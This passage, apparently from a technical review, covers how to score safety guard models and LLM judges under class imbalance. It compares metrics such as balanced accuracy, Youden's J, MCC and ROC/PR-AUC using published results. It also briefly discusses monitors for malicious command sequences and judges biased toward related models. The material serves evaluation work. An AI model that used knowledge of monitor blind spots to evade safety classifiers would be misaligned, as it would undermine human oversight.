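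Large models also make keyword-like mistakes. Of GPT-5's 329 errors on responses, Hu and colleagues attribute 143 to safe text that only mentions something related to harm, such as a refusal or advice on crisis support. Items like these, and harmful items without explicit vocabulary, help distinguish a guard model from a keyword filter. Chu and colleagues found many harmful items without such vocabulary. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts in their test, and about 69% of those took the form of a gossip-style question common on Taiwanese forums.

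A program that always gives the same answer is also worth scoring when the task is to assign harm categories. Pinzuti and colleagues asked language models to assign unsafe posts to a category after seeing one example of each category. They tested the three largest categories, using 100 posts from each, and repeated the test five times. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, scored 100% on suicide and self-harm and 0% on both violence and controlled substances. A program that answered "suicide and self-harm" every time would get the same scores, but Pinzuti and colleagues describe a similar result from a single run as perfect performance in suicide detection.

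Because the three categories have equal test sizes, the model's constant answer averages only 33.3%, which makes the problem easy to see. In the full dataset, suicide and self-harm makes up about 56% of the items with a listed category, so the same answer would score much higher there. The imbalance didn't cause this behaviour, since the model saw one example per category and wasn't trained on the dataset.

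### How skewed data produces a default answer

Suppose a fraction p of the test items are unsafe, and a text is L times as likely to appear among unsafe items as among safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the text is unsafe are L × p / (1 − p). To maximize accuracy, a classifier should flag the text only when those odds exceed one, that is, when L exceeds (1 − p) / p. On balanced data, any evidence that the text is unsafe is enough. If only 5% of items are unsafe, the text must be more than 19 times as likely to appear among unsafe items as among safe ones.

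A model's reluctance to flag is reasonable only if real traffic has the same mix of classes as the test data and a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. Otherwise it is a fault, and a developer can build it in without noticing.

Fine-tuning on imbalanced data favours the common label because standard training minimises the average error over all items, and the larger class contributes most of the total. A model that has learned little about the text can still reduce its error by making the common label more likely for every item.

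Prompt selection can have the same effect without any training. A developer who tries several wordings of a judge's instructions on mostly safe data and keeps the most accurate one will tend to choose a wording that seldom flags anything. Hu and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions with each of two models. On responses, DeepSeek with basic instructions was the most accurate of the six combinations, at 96.2%, and found 32.2% of the harmful labels. GPT-5 with examples taken from responses found the most, 51.8%, but had the lowest accuracy, at 93.1%.

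Many guards output a probability that a text is unsafe, and in threshold tuning the developer chooses the cutoff above which the text is flagged. On mostly safe data, lowering the cutoff usually adds more false alarms than correct detections, so the most accurate cutoff is high. A cutoff that is too high is the easiest of these faults to repair, because the developer can change it without retraining the model. On mostly unsafe data, all of these procedures lead the model to flag too much instead.

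### What experiments with skewed training data found

Skewed training data sometimes does little damage. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on data with a natural mix, in which 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, and on two balanced versions. They tested each model on 665 other prompts, 20% of them unsafe. The published rates give these counts.

| Training data | Training items | Caught, of 133 unsafe | False alarms, of 532 safe | Precision | Recall |
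|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural mix | 16,267 | 125 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.940 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Balanced, without generated prompts | 1,078 | 130 | 9 | 0.935 | 0.977 |

The natural mix gave higher precision and slightly lower recall, as the odds formula predicts. Chu and colleagues conclude that a natural mix helps a guard avoid flagging too much. The evidence is weak, because the first two models differ by only three catches and four false alarms.

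The two training sets also differ in size. Both contain about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the natural one has about 15,100 safe prompts and the balanced one only 1,168. The extra safe prompts could have reduced false alarms regardless of the ratio of safe to unsafe prompts. A fairer comparison would hold the number of training items fixed, or keep all the safe prompts and give the unsafe ones more weight. Llama Guard 3 could also already recognise many unsafe prompts, which probably helped. Ordinary training worked poorly on the guard-training data described earlier, where 3.6% of pairs were harmful.

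Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, varied the mix over a much wider range. Unsupervised elicitation means getting accurate judgements from a language model without human labels, so a developer can't check or correct the class mix. The researchers used model-written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, then tested whether each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

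Two of the methods look for a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for one along which a claim and its negation get opposite, confident answers. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. Both did significantly worse when all the solutions in the training set were correct than when the set was balanced. When all the solutions were incorrect, both did about as well as with balanced data, or better.

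The second result, that performance held up when every solution was incorrect, surprised the researchers. Both methods pair each solution with the answers "true" and "false", and subtract the average activation for each answer. If every solution is correct, every "true" pairing is a true statement, so the subtraction should remove information about truth along with the effect of the added word. The same reasoning applies when every solution is incorrect. At least for these methods, then, the damage can depend on which class is larger as well as on its share of the data.

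A second experiment is closer to safety monitoring. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe data, only one method exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter model. The skew could not affect this method because it learned from a separate set of easy labelled examples.

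That dataset has other problems besides imbalance. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that results were already poor with balanced training, partly because of features such as answer length. The two classes also differed in source, since a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

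### Testing a model for reliance on the dominant class

The quickest test is to compare a model's flag rate, the share of all items it flags, with the prevalence of unsafe items. A rate far below prevalence suggests that the model defaults to "safe", and a rate far above it suggests that the model defaults to "unsafe". In the TWGuard test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 89 of the 665 prompts, or 13.4%, when 20% were unsafe. A flag rate close to prevalence proves little, because a model can flag the right number of items and choose the wrong ones. Even a model that flags items at random will match prevalence on average if its chance of flagging each item equals the share of unsafe items.

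Hu and colleagues' graders show why a second test is necessary. The table classes every response decision as harmful or safe, ignoring severity, and shows what accuracy would be on a test with equal numbers of each.

| Grader | Flag rate | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy, 2.9% harmful | Accuracy, 50% harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "no harm" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 32.2% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 65.3% |
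| GPT-5 | 6.1% | 47.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% | 71.6% |

DeepSeek flagged 2.4% of the data, close to the true share of 2.9%, but it missed about two thirds of the harmful labels. On the even mix, DeepSeek's accuracy falls by 31 points and GPT-5's by 22, and the ranking of the three reverses. A large drop in accuracy when the smaller class gains weight suggests that the original overall accuracy depended on the larger class.

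The tester can calculate this from recall and specificity without rerunning the model. A new run is necessary only if the developer chooses a new cutoff for each mix, or if the model receives other test items along with the one it is classifying.

Matched pairs make the test harder to pass by accident. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe item on the same topic, as alike as possible in wording and length, and the model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. A model that gives every item the same label gets half of the items right but none of the pairs. A program that flags items at random gets at most a quarter of the pairs on average.

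Both texts in a pair should also have the same kind of author, human or model. In Canavan and colleagues' mathematics data, language models wrote both the correct and incorrect solutions. In Chu and colleagues' data, a model wrote unsafe variants of prompts that people had typed, so a classifier could treat machine-written style as a sign of harm. Pinzuti and colleagues avoided that problem by having GPT-3.5 write safe and unsafe versions of the same posts. But they asked for the safe versions to be hopeful, and they warn that differences in style may have made the task easier.

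The remaining test, and the most expensive, uses unseen prompts from sources that the model's developer could not have used in training. Fomin's results show that a random split of an old dataset is not enough, because the test half shares its sources with the training half.

### Telling class dominance from overfitting

Models often score poorly on unseen prompts for one of two reasons, which need different fixes. One is class dominance, where the model favours one label and its overall score falls because the new test has more of the other class. The other is overfitting to a benchmark, where the model has learned features of particular datasets and its recall or specificity falls on new ones.

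To check whether a different class mix explains a model's lower accuracy on a new test, a tester can multiply the model's existing recall by the new test's share of positive cases, multiply its existing specificity by the share of negative cases, and add the results. The sum is the accuracy to expect if only the mix has changed, so any shortfall from it must have another cause.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the accuracy of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, fell from 91.0% on prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones, 135 of which were harmful. Over the whole test, the model had a recall of 82.0% and a specificity of 91.2%. If those rates had held on the new prompts, its accuracy there would have been about 83%. The change in class shares therefore explains only a small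 part of the fall, and the margin of error of 8.2 points is far too small to explain the rest. Young suspects that public benchmark prompts had leaked into the training data but can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since many disguise a harmful request as business or research.

Overfitting can also look like a preference for one class. On new sources, the word-based classifier in *MaliciousSkillBench* flagged 82.5% of skills as malicious when only 60.6% were, but most of its false alarms came from one unfamiliar source. Balancing the data only partly reduced the false-alarm rate, from 62.4% to 43.3%. A higher cutoff would also have reduced false alarms, but more varied benign training data would address the overfitting that caused them.

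### When to rebalance the test set

A natural mix is best for estimating how a model will perform in use, including how many of its flags will be wrong. If 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, as in the full TWGuard dataset, rather than 20%, precision would fall from 0.992 to about 0.97 for the model trained on a natural mix and from 0.962 to about 0.89 for the model trained on a balanced one. Testers should also choose a cutoff on the natural mix, or adjust it for that mix, and consider the consequences of misses and false alarms.

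Rebalancing is better for comparing how well models recognise each class, and for exposing a model that gives the same answer every time. Safety-Flag, a test of safe-or-unsafe decisions, has a balanced design. For very rare harms, adding unsafe items is often the only option. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal intent, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a random sample would need about 200,000 messages to include 100 with such signs.

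Adding items from the smaller class is usually better than deleting items from the larger one. Deleting safe items makes the estimate of the false-alarm rate less certain, and that rate matters most when nearly all traffic is safe. Copying unsafe items changes the class shares but adds no new evidence about recall. New items should come from the same range of sources as the existing ones, because a model can still score well on a balanced test by recognising the source. If the tester also records the original class shares, anyone can recalculate the overall score for the natural mix.

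## Choosing a score for a safe-or-unsafe decision

Once the test data are sound, a tester can measure the recall and specificity of each guard model or judge. If one classifier is better on both, the tester can choose it. Otherwise the tester has to trade recall against specificity. Most single scores include an implicit trade-off between the two, so two scores can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

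### Scores calculated from the confusion matrix

In these formulas, TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The prevalence of unsafe items is p, and the share of all items that the classifier flags is q.

- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2.
- Youden's J = recall + specificity − 1, or recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0 for random flagging and 1 for a perfect classifier. Because J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, the two always give the same ranking.
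- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Macro-F1, the equal-weight F1 of the crash example, is the average of F1 for the unsafe class and F1 for the safe class, which is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).
- Matthews correlation (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)), the correlation between true and predicted labels.
- Cohen's kappa = (accuracy − E) / (1 − E), where E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) is the agreement that chance alone would produce.

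The table applies them to the guard model from the earlier worked example. The model's recall stays at 0.80 and its false-alarm rate at 0.10 while prevalence changes.

| Score | 1% unsafe | 5% unsafe | 50% unsafe | 95% unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
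| MCC | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

F1 rises with the prevalence of unsafe items, because a larger share of the flagged items are then unsafe. At 95% prevalence, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.97, which is higher than the guard's. F1 also depends on which class the tester calls positive. At 5% prevalence, the guard's F1 is 0.43 for the unsafe class and 0.94 for the safe class. Macro-F1, MCC and kappa don't depend on that choice, but all three are highest near an even split and fall as either class becomes more dominant.

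Balanced accuracy and J stay the same only if the added items resemble the old ones. Suppose a tester adds 9,000 obviously safe prompts to the guard's original 1,000 and the guard flags none of them. Specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and J from 0.70 to 0.79, although the guard has not improved. F1 stays at 0.43 because it ignores true negatives, which is usually a weakness but here keeps the easy prompts from inflating the score.

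### Scores that need no cutoff

Each cutoff a developer could set on a guard's probabilities gives a different confusion matrix. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every cutoff, and the precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against recall. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC are the areas under these curves. The AUC in the tests of malicious-prompt detectors above is ROC-AUC.

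McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in matching form:

ROC-AUC = 1 − average of f(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of f(t) / q(t)

Here the cutoff t is set to each unsafe item's score in turn, f(t) is the false-alarm rate at that cutoff, and q(t) is the share of all items flagged. Prevalence appears only in the second formula, both directly and through q(t). A model that scores items at random has a ROC-AUC of 0.5 and a PR-AUC equal to the prevalence.

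In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulation to test how class balance affects ROC-AUC and PR-AUC. They drew scores for 10,000 items, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The typical ROC-AUC stayed constant, while PR-AUC changed drastically. In one example, the same point on the ROC curve has a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99 negatives per positive. Subtracting the random baseline from PR-AUC, dividing by it or rescaling did not remove the effect of class balance, because the size of that effect depends on the classifier.

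If a judge gives only yes-or-no labels, its ROC curve has a single point between the two corners. The area under the straight lines joining that point to the corners equals the judge's balanced accuracy.

### Choosing a judge to compare models

Testers often use a judge to find out which of several models breaks the rules less often. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right measure of a judge for this purpose. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge will report

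measured rate = recall × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

The first term counts violations that the judge catches, and the second counts safe responses that it wrongly flags. Collecting the terms in x gives measured rate = false-alarm rate + J × x. The false-alarm rate adds the same constant to every model's result and disappears when the tester subtracts one model from another:

measured difference = J × true difference

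A judge with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would measure true violation rates of 5% and 10% as 13.5% and 17%. The five-point difference is measured as 3.5 points because J, the recall minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.70. A judge with a J of zero would report the same rate for every model.

Collot and colleagues add three requirements for a judge's score. It should not depend on the class mix of the gold set, it should not change when the tester swaps the labels "positive" and "negative", and it should reflect errors on both classes. The first requirement matters because gold sets are usually lopsided, and discarding safe items to balance the classes wastes expensive labels. F1 fails all three, and macro-F1 fails the first. Collot and colleagues reject kappa because it measures consistency between two annotators, whereas a gold set supplies the right answers. They recommend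 reporting balanced accuracy instead of J only because a scale from 0 to 1 is more familiar.

Two pairs of judges at Meta, each tested on a gold set of 1,000 items, illustrate the argument. Case 1 concerns safety violations, with a prevalence of 8.3%. Case 2 concerns whether responses follow a required format, with a prevalence of 20%.

| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
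|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True positives | 63 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| False negatives | 20 | 36 | 150 | 160 |
| False positives | 133 | 69 | 20 | 0 |
| True negatives | 784 | 848 | 780 | 800 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
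| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |

In Case 1, judge B scores higher than judge A on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 but lower on balanced accuracy. In Case 2, judge B never raises a false alarm but misses four violations in five, and it scores higher than judge A only on accuracy. Collot and colleagues conclude that judge A is the better choice in both cases.

They also ran 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. In each scenario, they found the judge that ordered the most pairs of models correctly, then checked whether each score, calculated on a separate gold set, would have picked that judge.

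| Score used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

When positives made up only 0.5% to 5% of the gold set, the loss from choosing by accuracy was more than double the loss on a balanced set. The loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly.

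The simulation's assumptions favour balanced accuracy, however. Each judge's recall and false-alarm rate are drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, so half the judges are worse than guessing, and in one scenario in eight all three are. Much of the task is then to avoid judges with a negative J, which few testers would consider anyway. The models' violation rates range from 1% to 50%, and two models differ by 16 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the two Claude models discussed at the start. The paper also reports 200 responses per model and 800 gold items in the main text, but 2,000 of each in the appendix. The simulation supports balanced accuracy over accuracy and F1 for rejecting bad judges, but it is weaker evidence about choosing between two decent judges for a close comparison, and it did not include MCC.

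### Sampling noise and absolute rates

J gives the average size of the difference a judge will report, but a tester also has to distinguish that difference from chance. The following calculation is not in Collot and colleagues' paper. Suppose a tester judges n separate responses from each of two models with true violation rates near p. The standard error of the measured difference is about √(2q(1 − q) / n), where q is the share of responses the judge flags. The noise therefore grows as the judge flags more responses, up to half of them.

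Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula that links this noise to MCC:

MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Dividing the measured difference, J × true difference, by its standard error and substituting this formula gives

signal-to-noise ratio = MCC × true difference × √(n / (2p(1 − p)))

MCC is the only quantity on the right-hand side that differs between judges. It therefore determines how small a difference a judge can detect with a given number of responses, and the number of responses needed to detect a given difference is proportional to 1 / MCC². The table applies this to the four judges, assuming the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points at the 5% significance level.

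| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Responses needed per model | 2,600 | 2,700 | 8,100 | 6,000 |
| Responses needed with a perfect judge | 480 | 480 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True rate in the gold set | 8.3% | 8.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Rate the judge reports | 19.6% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

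In Case 1, the judges are nearly tied. Judge A preserves more of the true difference, but its extra false alarms add noise that cancels almost all of that advantage. In Case 2, the order reverses, and judge A needs about a third more responses than judge B. Neither measure firmly shows which judge is better in Case 2, because one judge caught only ten more of the gold set's 200 violations than the other.

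Which judge is better also depends on how often the models break the rules. If the violation rate were 1%, judge B in Case 1 would need about 10% fewer responses than judge A, because nearly all responses would be safe and B's lower false-alarm rate would matter more. At 20%, judge A would need fewer. A tester should therefore calculate MCC from the judge's recall, its false-alarm rate and the violation rate expected from the models, rather than copy the MCC from a gold set with a different mix of safe and unsafe responses.

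With a very large test, sampling noise matters little, but J still affects how large a true gap between two models must be to offset a judge's bias. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the same error rates for every model, although judges can favour responses from related models. Suppose two models both have a violation rate of 8.3%, but a judge's false-alarm rate is one point higher on one of them. Their measured rates will differ by about 0.9 points. Offsetting that error would take a true gap of 1.5 points with judge A, whose J is 0.61, and 1.9 points with judge B, whose J is 0.49. This favours judge A if both judges have the same bias, which the tester would have to check.

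Neither J nor MCC measures how far a reported rate is from the truth. In Case 1, the true violation rate is 8.3%, but judge A's results give more than twice that rate and judge B's give 11.6%. A company that published judge A's figure would greatly overstate the problem unless it corrected for the judge's errors when converting test results into real rates.

### The case for MCC, and the replies

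The best-known argument for MCC is that it has advantages over accuracy and F1. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) work through six invented medical confusion matrices, including these three.

| Example | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 91 sick, 9 healthy | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
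| 50 sick, 50 healthy | 47 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 11 sick, 89 healthy | 2 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The first classifier recognises none of the healthy people but has an F1 of 0.95. The third misses most sick patients despite an accuracy of 0.90. MCC is low in all three examples, and Chicco and Jurman conclude that researchers in every field should prefer it to accuracy and F1. However, J would also be low, at −0.01, 0.04 and 0.17, so these examples do not favour MCC over J.

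Chicco and colleagues show that MCC is the geometric mean of J and markedness, which is precision plus negative predictive value minus one. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that are safe. MCC is therefore high only when recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high, whereas a high J guarantees only high recall, high specificity and a high value for at least one of the other two.

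In one example from Chicco and colleagues, a test catches 100 of 101 sick patients and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy people. Its J is 0.94, but its MCC is only 0.14 because 2% of its flags are correct. They warn against reading the low MCC as random guessing. A positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before, and a negative one nearly rules it out. The test could be useful as a first screen before a more careful examination, but it would be a poor basis for treatment. A guard with the same rates could choose which messages a second model reads, but it should not suspend accounts by itself.

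The recommended default is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), but Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus 1) is recommended for comparing results from different datasets. Suppose one classifier has a recall and specificity of 0.7 on a balanced dataset, and another has 0.8 for both on a dataset with 5% positives. The second is better at recognising each class, and its J is higher (0.6 versus 0.4), yet its MCC is lower (0.3 versus 0.4). Guard models are often published with results from different test sets, so J is the recommended score for many of the comparisons a reader would want to make.

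Foody (2023) replies in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that the claims for both scores assume perfect reference labels. When the labels contain errors, even scores that should not depend on prevalence vary with it. For example, a classifier with a true recall and specificity of 0.8 has a true J of 0.6. If a tenth of the reference labels in each class are wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes, its measured J is about 0.29 at 10% prevalence and 0.45 at 30%.

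Errors that the classifier shares with the reference labels can instead make it look too good. Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and scored it against reference labels that were wrong 30% of the time, always where the classifier was also wrong. With equal class sizes, its apparent recall and specificity are both 0.8, so J and MCC are both 0.6. A guard could get such a score if a related model wrote the reference labels and made many of the same mistakes. Switching to another formula would not reveal the problem, but having people independently relabel a sample might.

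Kappa is useful for checking agreement between annotators because neither set of labels has to be treated as correct. It still falls when one label is rare, so a low kappa on mostly safe data does not by itself show that annotators disagree about what counts as unsafe. The tester should also report how often annotators agree on each label.

### ROC-AUC or PR-AUC for rare harms

Many researchers prefer PR-AUC when positives are rare. Richardson and colleagues trace this preference to a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which warned that ROC curves can give an overly optimistic picture of performance on skewed data. When there are many safe items, a large increase in false alarms barely changes the false-alarm rate but sharply lowers precision. Chicco and Jurman also advised checking the areas under both curves but focusing on PR-AUC when there is no fixed cutoff.

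McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule. Their formulas show that ROC-AUC weights all false alarms equally, while PR-AUC divides the false-alarm rate by the share of items flagged. That share is small at high cutoffs, so PR-AUC gives the most weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring items.

For example, suppose a guard ranks ten prompts from most to least suspicious, and the two unsafe prompts come second and sixth. Its ROC-AUC is 0.69, and its PR-AUC, calculated as the average precision at the two unsafe prompts, is 0.42. The table shows how these scores change if either unsafe prompt moves up one place, past a safe prompt.

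| Change | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Second place to first | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Sixth place to fifth | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Either correction improves ROC-AUC equally, but the one at the top improves PR-AUC more than seven times as much. McDermott and colleagues argue that testers who don't know how people will use a model should use ROC-AUC, because they have no reason to prefer one correction to the other. They also recommend it when misses are especially harmful, since the unsafe items a model misses are the ones with low scores. They recommend PR-AUC only when false positives are much more harmful than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

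The fairness concern arises because groups with more positives tend to fill the top of the ranking. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. McDermott and colleagues repeatedly tried 15 random changes to the ranking and kept the best one. Choosing by PR-AUC improved the model for the first group but made it worse for the second, while choosing by ROC-AUC improved it for both. A guard used in two languages could develop the same problem if unsafe prompts were much more common in one of them. The evidence from four public datasets is weaker. The bias grew with the difference between the groups' rates of positives, but results were mixed where the rates were similar. The mathematical proof also assumes that scores for one group are perfectly calibrated, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of being positive.

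The belief that PR-AUC is better for imbalanced data has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues found 424 publications that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. The most commonly cited paper, by Davis and Goadrich, discussed the curves rather than the areas under them.

Supporters of PR-AUC are still right that ROC-AUC covers many cutoffs that nobody would use. A company is unlikely to run a guard that flags half of all harmless messages, but that part of the curve counts as much as any other. McDermott and colleagues' advice about costly misses therefore applies to a guard only if the company can accept a low cutoff.

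Richardson and colleagues propose measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 10%. In a test of two models that predict where antibodies bind, ROC-AUC was 0.89 and 0.87, a gap of 0.02, while PR-AUC was 0.74 and 0.65, a gap of 0.09. Restricting the ROC area to false-alarm rates below 10% widened its gap to 0.07. The PR-AUC gap was therefore larger mainly because PR-AUC gives more weight to the highest-scored examples. Partial ROC-AUC does this too, but it doesn't depend on prevalence.

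Adding trivial safe items inflates ROC-AUC as easily as it inflates specificity. When Richardson and colleagues added negatives that scored below every positive, ROC-AUC rose towards 1 and PR-AUC did not change. They argue, correctly, that ROC-AUC reflects an easier task, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell an easier task from a better model. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue for dropping ROC-AUC as the standard, but MCC requires a cutoff, so it can't be used to compare models before the developer has chosen one.

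### Models that fail in opposite directions

*Safety-Flag* (Yibo Hu, 2026) shows how much a single score can leave out, even on balanced data. The benchmark combines seven existing tests: BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. These tests cover harmful requests and responses, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, immoral actions, attempts to bypass safeguards, and toxic language. Each supplies 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, and the model decides whether to flag each one. The table gives results for five older open-weight models.

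| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Youden's J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 0.793 | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 0.733 | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 0.443 | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.08 |

Llama flags 85% of benign content, while OLMo misses 54% of harmful content. Llama would look almost as good as Gemma on a test with only harmful items, and OLMo would look best of the five on a test with only benign items. Accuracy and J rank the models the same way because the test is balanced, and neither score shows whether a model tends to flag benign content or miss harmful content.

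All four guard models that Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models on average, but two missed far more harmful content. On the six tests other than Ethics, the general-purpose models averaged a false-alarm rate of 32.9% and a miss rate of 18.2%. Llama Guard 3 had rates of 4.8% and 34.5%, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, had rates of 3.8% and 50.2%. WildGuard (13.1% and 10.9%) and Aegis (18.7% and 16.7%) were below the general-purpose averages on both errors, though the training data of each overlapped with the test of the same name.

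These rates also depend on the instructions. Hu asked models to answer A for "flag" and B for "do not flag", then swapped the letters on three of the tests. After the swap, Gemma's false-alarm rate on the WildGuard test fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%, so it went from seeming too strict to being too lenient on the same task.

### Putting a cost on each kind of error

A tester who can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can compare classifiers directly. Hu uses a version of the cost formula introduced earlier, with a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing λ:

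expected cost per item = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × λ × miss rate

Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B are useful to compare because each is better at avoiding a different kind of error. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages (1%) are harmful and the other 9,900 are benign.

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5 | 2,693 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 1,495 |
| Difference | 18.6 fewer with Gemma | 1,198 more with Gemma |

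Gemma avoids 18.6 misses at the price of 1,198 extra false alarms, or about 64 per miss avoided. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 64 false alarms. The same comparison at other levels of prevalence uses the formula

break-even λ = ((1 − p) / p) × (27.2 − 15.1) / (26.1 − 7.5)

At 50% prevalence, Gemma is better if a miss is more than 0.65 times as serious as a false alarm. At 5%, a miss must be more than about 12 times as serious for Gemma to be better. At 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal intent, it must be more than about 1,300 times as serious.

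The formula also shows how heavily the simpler scores weight a miss relative to a false alarm. Accuracy sets λ to 1, and Qwen would score higher on it at 1% prevalence. Balanced accuracy gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of specificity, which amounts to setting λ to (1 − p) / p, or 99 at 1% prevalence, so Gemma scores higher. Qwen is the better choice for a tester who thinks a miss is about 30 times as bad as a false alarm, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

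A comparison of models should also include a baseline that never flags anything. Hu calculates which of several models has the lowest cost at different prevalences and finds that OLMo is best at 1% for the cost ratios tested (λ = 1, 5 and 10). But the baseline would have a lower cost than OLMo in all three cases, because OLMo beats it only when λ exceeds about 21. The threshold is about 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 29 for Gemma.

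These figures depend heavily on the test items and the instructions. Safety-Flag's benign items include prompts written to provoke false alarms, so false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic are probably lower, which would change every break-even. On the WildGuard items alone, the break-even between Gemma and Qwen at 1% prevalence is about 86 with the original instructions. With the answer letters swapped, both models have a false-alarm rate of 6%, but Gemma misses 30% of harmful items and Qwen misses 33%, so Gemma is better at any cost ratio. A company should measure false-alarm and miss rates with its own instructions before calculating costs.

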